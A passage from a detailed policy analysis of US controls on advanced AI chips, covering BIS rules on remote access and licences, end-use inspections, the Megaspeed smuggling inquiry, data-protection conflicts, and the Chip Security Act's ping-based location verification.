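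The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can hardly seize chips already installed abroad, but it can block the operator's future orders. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so an operator might challenge penalties for past rentals.

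### What operators have to find out

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, an operator has to find out:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies;
- whether the customer is renting on behalf of someone else;
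- how much computing power such customers can use, across all linked sites;
- whether a customer's work qualifies for the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

A cautious operator will also add together the TPP rented by all its Chinese customers. The rule's summary refers to significant volumes going to "companies", while its introduction refers to "an entity", so it would be risky to assume that each customer has a separate allowance. If one customer with a parent in Shenzhen rents 400 H100s and an unrelated one with a parent in Shanghai rents 300, their combined TPP is about 11 million. A third Chinese customer renting 100 more would raise the total to about 12.6 million.

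An operator can answer some of these questions from its contracts and bills. The recommender exemption requires more than these records, because the operator needs some reason to believe that a customer is ranking videos and not training a language model. A signed statement from the customer is the least intrusive evidence and the easiest to fake. Traffic and power measurements would be better evidence, but the operator would have to monitor its customer more closely to get them.

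As with the 2024 cloud proposal, an operator has to question every customer to find the few the rule concerns, and it takes a legal risk if it avoids asking. It will therefore hold ownership records for many companies the rule does not concern.

Headquarters are also easier to move than chips. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A firm that relocates and has no Chinese parent might fall outside the control even if its founders, engineers and customers are still mostly in China. Due diligence on ownership should reveal such cases, but the licence requirement depends on where a firm has its headquarters.

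### Five more countries, and an exemption for American firms

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

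This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. Microsoft can thus equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one for the same servers. The US government learns about Microsoft's shipment from a report rather than a licence application, so it does not decide whether to approve the shipment before the chips leave.

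The exemption covers only the country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia that rents more than 760 H100s to a Chinese developer is still subject to the data-centre control. In the rule's summary, BIS offers no evidence that American-owned chips are safer from remote misuse, and a Chinese customer can rent chips from American or foreign companies.

The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and, for the first time, for the weights of some AI models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

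### The January 2026 conditions for China

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the policy into effect on 15 January. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for these sales. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 is too fast.

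Under the licence conditions, the exporter must describe how the Chinese recipient screens its own customers and protects its building. If the recipient rents the chips out, the exporter must also list the intended remote users that are in China or seven other places, or have parent companies there. The exporter must confirm that nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence work, and that exports of the product to China and Macau will stay below half of the product's US sales.

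One licence condition requires the exporter to verify that the recipient and its cloud customers will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. When BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule in November, it removed the general export classification for weights, but this condition remains. A licence can restrict things that no general export rule covers, because the buyer accepts the restriction in exchange for the chips.

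Before the chips leave, an independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the sale apart from its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The test is a good check against sellers shipping a faster chip under a slower one's name, but it does not show who will use the chips.

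To check a data centre's customers for military links, BIS relies mostly on what companies tell it. A Chinese data centre screens its own customers and describes its procedures to Nvidia, which passes the description to BIS. The data centre has a commercial reason to keep its customers, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to believe the data centre. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications using any methods it considers appropriate. It estimated that 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each, which is too little time to investigate a data centre's customers.

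The January and November rules do not fit together well. A Chinese company that wants H200s in Shanghai can ask for case-by-case review. If it wants to own the same chips in Malaysia, the January rule keeps the presumption of refusal, but if it rents them there from someone else, the November rule restores case-by-case review. There may be diplomatic or commercial reasons for these differences, but ease of inspection does not explain them, since American officials would probably find it easier to visit Malaysia than Shanghai.

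### Checking in person

BIS carries out two kinds of end-use check. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer exists, has a suitable building and seems likely to use the goods as it claims. A post-shipment verification establishes whether the goods arrived and are still there.

An inspector need not examine every server. Suppose a data centre reports 4,000 servers of eight chips each, but has secretly sent 10% of them to China. The inspector takes the seller's list of serial numbers, picks 30 at random, and asks to see those machines. The chance that at least one is missing is:

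1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 1% of the servers are missing, an inspector using the same sample size has about a one in four chance of detecting it, and would need to check about 300 servers to raise that chance to 95%. The method also assumes that the serial numbers are genuine. A dishonest operator could put copied labels on dummy machines or borrow servers for the day, so an inspector should switch on some of the machines.

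Even a complete count of the chips does not show who uses them remotely, which is the main issue under the November rule. To find out, the inspector needs contracts, customer records and access logs, and has to trust that the operator hasn't altered them.

BIS has few people to do this work. It posts roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and as recently as 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries in the November rule. Embassy staff and agents sent from the United States help. Together they complete more than a thousand checks a year worldwide, but these cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave BIS about $191 million in 2025 and raised that by more than a fifth for 2026. This budget must also pay for reviewing licence applications under the new rule.

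American officials need the host government's consent to inspect a data centre abroad, because international law forbids a state to exercise police powers in another's territory without it. An operator's agreement to inspections in its licence does not replace that consent. Some governments let American officers visit companies freely, while others insist on accompanying them. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges visits there and accompanies the inspectors, so they cannot make surprise visits to Chinese companies.

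In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy to put pressure on governments that prevent its checks. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export American goods to that company. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese parties off the Unverified List after completing checks, and moved several Russian ones to the Entity List because the Russian government had not allowed checks. The policy works on governments that want their companies to keep buying American goods.

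Host governments also have powers that BIS lacks, such as searching premises and arresting people. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. That July, Malaysia began requiring 30 days' notice of onward shipments of American AI chips. Under the November rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. That threat might encourage more enforcement of this kind, or it might make their governments less willing to cooperate with American investigators.

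### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how these checks work when BIS suspects a large customer. American investigators want to know whether Nvidia chips it bought ended up in China. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites trade records showing that Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. That is about 25 times BIS's 2025 budget. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

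The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

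Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that American authorities sought records about Megaspeed in late 2024, but he did not say which authorities (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026). EconoTimes also reported on 7 December 2026 that nobody had filed formal charges.

What happened inside the Commerce Department after the June visit is disputed, and most of the story comes from unnamed sources. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces part of the original New York Times report. According to that report, Teter emailed the investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with the company broke procedure and might taint the case. The Times's sources said the government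 moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, adds from the same report that the email came in August 2025, that the agents declined a meeting, and that the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. Citing other press reports, YAC News, an advocacy outlet, says that weeks after Teter telephoned Kessler, investigators had to clear all contact with Nvidia through him. It says a separate order barred them from naming Megaspeed in external communications. It cautions that the sequence does not prove that the call caused the instruction or that the instruction changed the investigation.

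A BIS spokesman replied that the agency "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. An unnamed Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to handle the case by the book and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. The joint statement promised to correct inaccurate reporting but did not specify any inaccuracies or mention Kessler or a pause.

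The documented facts show some of the limits of enforcement. BIS could get sales records from Nvidia because Nvidia is an American company under its jurisdiction, and it could enter Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's help. Yet neither department has published what the inspectors found, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the company was still not on the list on 10 November, about 17 months after the visit. A criminal case can take that long for good reasons. But the trade records also continue for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the total does not show how much arrived in that time or from whom.

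Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that separates allegations from official records, notes that Singapore asked for American help in September 2025. Singapore's government says it received "limited information or assistance". If that is right, the country whose officers had helped BIS gain access could not get what it needed for its own investigation.

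If the anonymous allegations are true, more information would not have solved the problem, because BIS already had the records and a team that wanted to pursue them. The company under scrutiny was a customer of Nvidia, which had access to the official in charge of licences. A written record of every contact between a company and senior officials, which an inspector general could read, would take little effort to keep and would help protect against both such influence and false accusations of it. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that leading Democrats on two congressional committees have begun their own investigation.

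### When European law restricts the answer

In a hypothetical case, a European cloud company wants 5,000 new chips for a data centre in Finland. One of its customers has a parent company in Shenzhen and rents 1,000 H100s. The American exporter asks for details of that customer to support its licence application, and a year later BIS demands the access logs.

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European law does not recognise or enforce a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Without such an agreement, a company that receives an order may still disclose the data if it has one lawful ground for using them and another for sending them abroad. A duty under American law does not count as a "legal obligation" that justifies using the data. A company that sends data abroad without a valid ground could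 be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The GDPR covers only the personal data in the file. This includes the names of contacts, individual owners and people who logged in, but usually not the customer's corporate name, its parent's headquarters or the number of chips. The company could remove most of those names from a licence application and still answer BIS's main questions, but it is harder to remove them from access logs without making the logs useless.

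The application also reaches Washington indirectly, because the European company gives the information to an American exporter under a contract. Nobody has ordered the company to do this, since it could do without the chips, so it can reasonably argue that Article 48 does not apply at that stage. If the exporter has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement for transfers to certified American companies, the company may also be able to send personal details lawfully. A European regulator might answer that the exporter is only passing the information on to BIS. Article 48 applies much more clearly to the later demand for logs.

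For non-personal data, the relevant law is the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Article 32 makes cloud providers take measures to prevent foreign governments from getting data held in the EU if that would conflict with European or national law, for instance on trade secrets. Where there is such a risk and no international agreement, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

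1. the order must give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by showing a link to particular suspects;
2. the provider must be able to have a court review its objections;
3. that court must be able to take account of the interests that European law protects.

Even then, the provider must hand over as little as the order permits and normally has to tell the customer first. A subpoena that an American court can review and that concerns one suspected smuggler has a fair chance of meeting these conditions. A standing duty to report every customer with a Chinese parent would probably fail the first condition, because it isn't tied to a specific suspect.

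The company's best precaution is to write disclosure terms into its customer contracts before it applies for a licence. A customer that has agreed to let BIS see its ownership and usage figures would have little basis to complain later that this revealed its trade secrets. The same clause would help American cloud companies, because the Stored Communications Act allows disclosures the customer consents to. It would not be enough for personal data, because a corporation cannot consent on behalf of its employees.

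### China's laws, and the American courts

China's restrictions are broader. Article 36 of its Data Security Law (2021) bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Serious violations can bring a fine of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of a business licence. A Chinese data centre that buys H200s under the January rule therefore needs to be careful about what it lets Nvidia pass on, especially if BIS asks a follow-up question.

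An operator in Malaysia keeps its customer records outside China, so Article 36 usually won't stop it from handing them over. But BIS also expects robust due diligence on ownership, and the operator has difficulty getting reliable information about a customer's parent company. China has made this research riskier. In 2023, several Chinese corporate databases restricted access from abroad, and police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients.

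The operator also faces a risk if it acts on what it learns. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations to carry out or assist foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue in Chinese courts. If the Malaysian operator drops a Chinese customer because BIS refused a licence, that customer might use the law against it. The risk is mainly to operators with staff or property in China, such as those with a subsidiary in Shanghai.

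American courts seldom accept foreign secrecy laws as a complete excuse for withholding records. They weigh the two countries' interests, and can punish a company for obeying its own government. In 2019, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. The banks argued that Chinese law required US investigators to request the records through the Chinese government. Two of the banks had agreed to American jurisdiction when they opened branches in the United States. A data centre might similarly agree to record demands in a licence.

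A foreign operator has little constitutional protection. Under *Verdugo-Urquidez*, the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when they are closely tied to American ones. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A data centre that loses its licence for refusing to identify a customer would therefore have trouble getting an American judge to consider whether the question was reasonable.

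## Tracking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

BIS has too few export control officers abroad to count every American AI chip in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would make companies do more of this work by requiring location verification, meaning any method of confirming where a chip is, for the advanced AI chips they send abroad. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that contains a version of the Act. As of 9 December, Congress had not voted on the bill.

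The Act's supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has counted those chips directly. Epoch AI, for example, estimates smuggling by running simulations on evidence from indictments and press investigations. Single cases can be very large. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. A regular check on each chip would have alerted investigators to a gap of that size.

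### Nineteen months in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate that month, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before anyone exported it or passed it on abroad.

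The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42 to none, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote and noted that prosecutors had charged a Super Micro co-founder a week earlier. The committee's text extended the deadline to a year and listed several acceptable methods, including site audits. Rehman suspects that chip industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines.

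Huizenga then rewrote the bill as an amendment to the defence bill. The text, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 28 June. By mid-July the Senate's defence bill was also likely to include the Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to a report reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

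Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the December defence bill takes language from all three bills. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS's November rule already requires licences for some remote access. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day and would then need final votes in both chambers. Negotiators may have altered Huizenga's terms since June.

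### What changed along the way

The June amendment is longer than the original bill and, on most points, weaker:

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Location verification on the chip itself | Site audits, company attestations, timed signals, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a draft rule after 270 |
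| Reporting diversion | Licence holders must promptly report credible information | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Government record | Commerce may record each chip's location and end user, with information from licence holders | The same record, with information from almost anyone in the supply chain |
| Verifying workloads | Commerce must study it, and require it if appropriate | No mention |

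The March text required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only to the extent that they fit the recommendations the Commerce Secretary sends to Congress, so the Secretary can keep the requirements light by recommending little. Commerce would study stronger methods within two years but would not have to impose any.

Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, and that an operator who knows the date can bring chips back or move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrive. He is right. Congress could fix this by adding the words "at random or short notice" to the bill, or Commerce could add them to its rule.

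A company attestation is a signed declaration that every chip is accounted for, and is different from the hardware attestation that a chip performs. The declaration must come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips until it disposes of them. Microsoft could vouch for its own servers in Malaysia, for example, while a Malaysian company would first have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable. This method is the cheapest and the easiest to abuse, because the company being checked supplies the evidence.

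The June text lets the Secretary of Commerce require different methods of checking where chips are for different regions and companies. Commerce could, for example, accept declarations from Microsoft but require timed signals from every other company in the same country. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would choose the method that suited them, but the text does not guarantee them that choice.

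The weaker reporting duty is a bigger loss. Under the original bill, a licence holder who learned that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with would have had to tell BIS. The June version only lets Commerce create such a duty, and focuses it on failed checks. It also gives companies reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting, which makes sense for network faults but could give a smuggler extra time before BIS is told.

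But the government's power to collect records grew. Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security. Neither version defines the "end user" whom the record would name. If the term covers only data-centre operators, the record would be a list of buildings and their owners. If it also covers companies that rent the chips, BIS would hold the customer lists of foreign cloud companies across much of the world.

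Huizenga dropped workload verification, which limited the bill to the least revealing information about a chip. The June text also excludes chips inside the United States, leaving out American owners with domestic data centres, who would have the best chance of winning a Fourth Amendment challenge.

### How a timed signal locates a chip

GPS is a poor way to find an AI chip. As AI Frontiers explains, satellite signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them. The bill's alternative is "ping-based" verification, which times a message between the chip and a trusted "landmark" server at a known address:

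1. The server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server halves the time the exchange took and multiplies it by the speed of the signal.

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

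Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and about 300 km in air. If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most one millisecond travelling each way, so the chip is within about 200 km of the server by fibre. A smuggler might have a faster radio link, so the safe limit is 300 km, about the farthest any signal can travel in a millisecond.

Real replies take longer than this because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign the number. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the calculated limit on the chip's distance grows by 750 km, assuming signals travel at the speed of light. An owner can also slow the reply on purpose. All these delays make the chip look farther away, and the owner can't make it look nearer than it is by tampering with the connection.

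Officials need more precision in places closer to the Chinese mainland, so the same software could be quite adequate in Malaysia and nearly useless in Taiwan. Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, is more than 1,900 km from the nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province. If a chip replies to a server in Johor within 12 milliseconds, it must be within 1,800 km, which rules out Hainan and the mainland. Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland coast, so a chip there would have to reply in little more than one millisecond to rule out the mainland.

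The method fails if someone copies the key off the chip. A smuggler could install the copied key on an ordinary computer in Johor, which would respond promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Someone who took control of the landmark server could also falsify the timing. Both versions of the bill would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the checks on a large scale. Large-scale cost is the right thing to estimate because a smuggler who spends a month extracting one key gains only one chip.

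A single ping shows that a particular chip is switched on, connected to a network, and within a certain distance of the server, but it doesn't reveal the street address. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which draws on an interview with the researcher Erich Grunewald, the method also doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. But several landmark servers together could narrow the area considerably, and months of pings would show when an operator opened a new cluster and how many chips it contained.

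Like an inspector's count, a ping does not show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented servers in Johor over the internet, the chips in them would pass every check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a chip's location "is only meaningful in context".

Pings also can't reach a chip that is in a crate or in a data centre with no outside connection. For offline sites, the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports the bill, recommends audits. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm one another's presence. These checks show only that the systems are still together, not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move all of them together to avoid detection.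 This method is less intrusive than a ping, but it would not catch a shell company that diverted an entire shipment before anyone installed it.

### What CSET found

In September 2026 CSET published the most thorough assessment of these methods. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared them on four criteria: whether officials can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well the method resists tampering, and how easily officials can repeat it. They found that timed signals and physical inspections did best, and judged timed signals more robust than other ways of locating a device remotely and than inventory software, video inspections, and inspections by post.

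CSET recommends combining pings with inspections. Pings would run centrally, and inspectors would visit when the results looked wrong. Inspection costs rise with the number of chips, while each extra ping costs almost nothing, so CSET expects pings to be more cost-effective in the long run. It calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". That is more cautious than IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier think-tank paper, which found a software-only system feasible and relatively cheap.

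CSET is only moderately favourable towards location checks. It expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also finds significant shortcomings that reduce the checks' net value, and it thinks the debate has given these shortcomings too little attention.

A smuggling case shows one such limit. Suppose a company in Johor sends 2,000 servers to Shenzhen. If the new owner leaves them connected, their replies will arrive too late to have come from Johor. If the owner blocks the pings, the landmark server will get no reply. Either way, the chips will keep working, since the bill does not require a kill switch. BIS would learn that something was wrong and could investigate the Johor company, but it would not get the servers back.

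A chip can also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a network fault. If companies abroad had a million chips to check every day and one in a thousand missed its check for these reasons, BIS would receive 1,000 alerts a day, about as many as the end-use checks it completes in a year. Software could group the alerts, since a faulty connection usually affects a whole rack, and most chips would presumably respond the next day. BIS would still need staff to sort through the remaining alerts.

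CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Without such a body, the original exporter may lose track of a chip after its first resale, and the third owner may never have heard of the licence. CSET would also let companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to make one compulsory, which is similar to the June amendment's approach.

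### What Nvidia can already do

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's voluntary monitoring service, already does some of this tracking. When Nvidia announced the service, Reuters reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers.

A customer can refuse the service unless Nvidia makes it a condition of sale, which the company is free to do for cloud companies outside the United States. Such a condition would work much like one in an export licence, but no legislature would have debated the terms, and the data would go to a supplier that wants to know how much its customers are likely to buy next year.

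Fleet Intelligence also collects power and utilisation figures, which the bill doesn't require and which give clues to the workload. BIS could try to obtain those figures from Nvidia, as it obtained the records of sales to Megaspeed. The software therefore gives a foreign cloud company more reason to worry about surveillance than a landmark server does.

The software's existence makes it harder to argue that location checks are impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement the measures. He said they put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah,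 of course we can do this." Newsroom America reported his account in November, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review.

Foster's account is plausible, although he wants the bill to pass and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Transformer reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, and the Heritage Foundation says engineers have shown they can locate H100s by timing signals. This doesn't show that the system would work for a million chips when a few owners are determined to cheat. The association's word "untested" is still fair at that scale, but "infeasible" looks hard to defend.

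Nvidia has also changed its emphasis on smuggling. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) reported that the company played it down, arguing that nobody could build a big data centre economically on smuggled chips. Techkoll, summarising other press reports, says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had reached China despite the restrictions.

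### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's public slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building either into its products would help hackers, because an enemy can steal any control that the US government can use.

The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill prohibits these features, but this is an overstatement. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip working outside an approved area. It says the same about mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security or need physical changes to the hardware. This wording does not ban the Secretary from requiring such mechanisms,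 and the amendment leaves BIS's other powers unchanged. The original bill would even have made Commerce study ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work. Congress could settle the matter by replacing "direct the Secretary to" with "permit the Secretary to".

A valid reply to a location ping proves a chip's identity without giving anyone access to the chip, so the ping is not itself a back door. It does add some risk, because the chip or a program beside it has to answer messages from outside, and an attacker might find a bug in the program that answers. Some operators also deliberately keep their most valuable machines off the internet. The operator could reduce the risk by passing all pings through one well-guarded gateway, though this would add a slight delay, and could ask for audits at its most sensitive sites.

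Critics often compare the bill to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each have held half of each chip's unique key, and officials with legal authority could have combined the halves to listen to calls. Privacy groups and technology companies objected, foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap, and the scheme had collapsed by 1996.

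The supporters' best answer is that the two kinds of key do different things. The government could have used its copy of a Clipper key to decrypt conversations. A chip that answers a ping uses its key only to sign the reply. The key never leaves the hardware, and the landmark server needs no secret to check the signature. Even if officials ran every landmark server, they could not use them to read a developer's training data or weights.

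Clipper is more useful as a warning about engineering. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Each call carried a data field that identified the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the field was genuine. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false fields until one passed. The government had kept the encryption method secret, so few outsiders could look for mistakes. Commerce could avoid the same problem by publishing the location protocol and paying people to attack it before requiring its use.

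### A map of valuable targets

If a complete record of exported chips leaked, it would create the same danger as a leaked national register, but for data centres across much of the world. Owners might accept the risk of telling Nvidia where their chips are but still object to putting every company's chip locations in one database.

The Center for AI Safety replies that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. The checks would work that way, but both versions of the bill let Commerce keep a central record of the results. A better reply is that officials rarely need all the detail. A landmark server could report only that a chip had passed, without sharing the timing data unless the chip failed. BIS would then know that 5,000 chips were somewhere in an approved region of Malaysia without knowing the building. For this to work, Commerce would have to choose not to use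 its power to record each chip's location.

The June amendment requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs stronger mechanisms, and to explain how its rule would apply in countries with their own privacy laws. The first duty does not cover the basic checks, which would come before the stronger mechanisms and would create the record.

### Customers who might buy elsewhere

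John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve America's lead in AI. A cloud company in Brazil might prefer a slightly slower chip that did not report to a server chosen by Washington, and Chinese manufacturers could advertise that their chips had no such tracking. In the same report, Feldgoise thought trackers could be effective in deterring smugglers.

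China's government has encouraged the distrust. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices in the packaging or the servers, not features of the chips, but the report can't have made Nvidia's denial more convincing in Beijing. When the Senate moved to include the three chip bills in the defence bill in July 2026, China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

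Beijing has a direct interest in the outcome because the June amendment covers every advanced data-centre chip that goes to a foreign country, including H200s that BIS licenses for China. A buyer in Shanghai would therefore have to answer pings, accept audits or use another method that Commerce trusted. China's commerce ministry would expect to supervise any visit by American officials.

Supporters answer that location checks could open markets, because BIS might approve larger shipments to countries it now considers risky, such as Malaysia, if it could tell where the chips were. The original bill listed this as an aim, and the June amendment calls for the Secretary to recommend looser controls for chips with good security mechanisms. But neither version guarantees buyers anything in return for accepting the checks. A firm commitment, such as faster licences for data centres that pass a year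 of location checks, would give honest customers a reason to cooperate.

The June amendment would also let the Secretary waive the requirements in case buyers do turn to foreign chips. The Secretary would first have to find that the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that export controls had failed to deal with the volume of foreign chips the law doesn't cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, and customers might already have signed contracts with other suppliers by then.

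## Demanding documents and model access: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union has no counterpart to the Chip Security Act. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI models and the products companies build on them. Chips matter under the Act only because training compute helps determine which models get the closest supervision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to disclose its compute, but it has to request this information from the developer, which may not own any chips.

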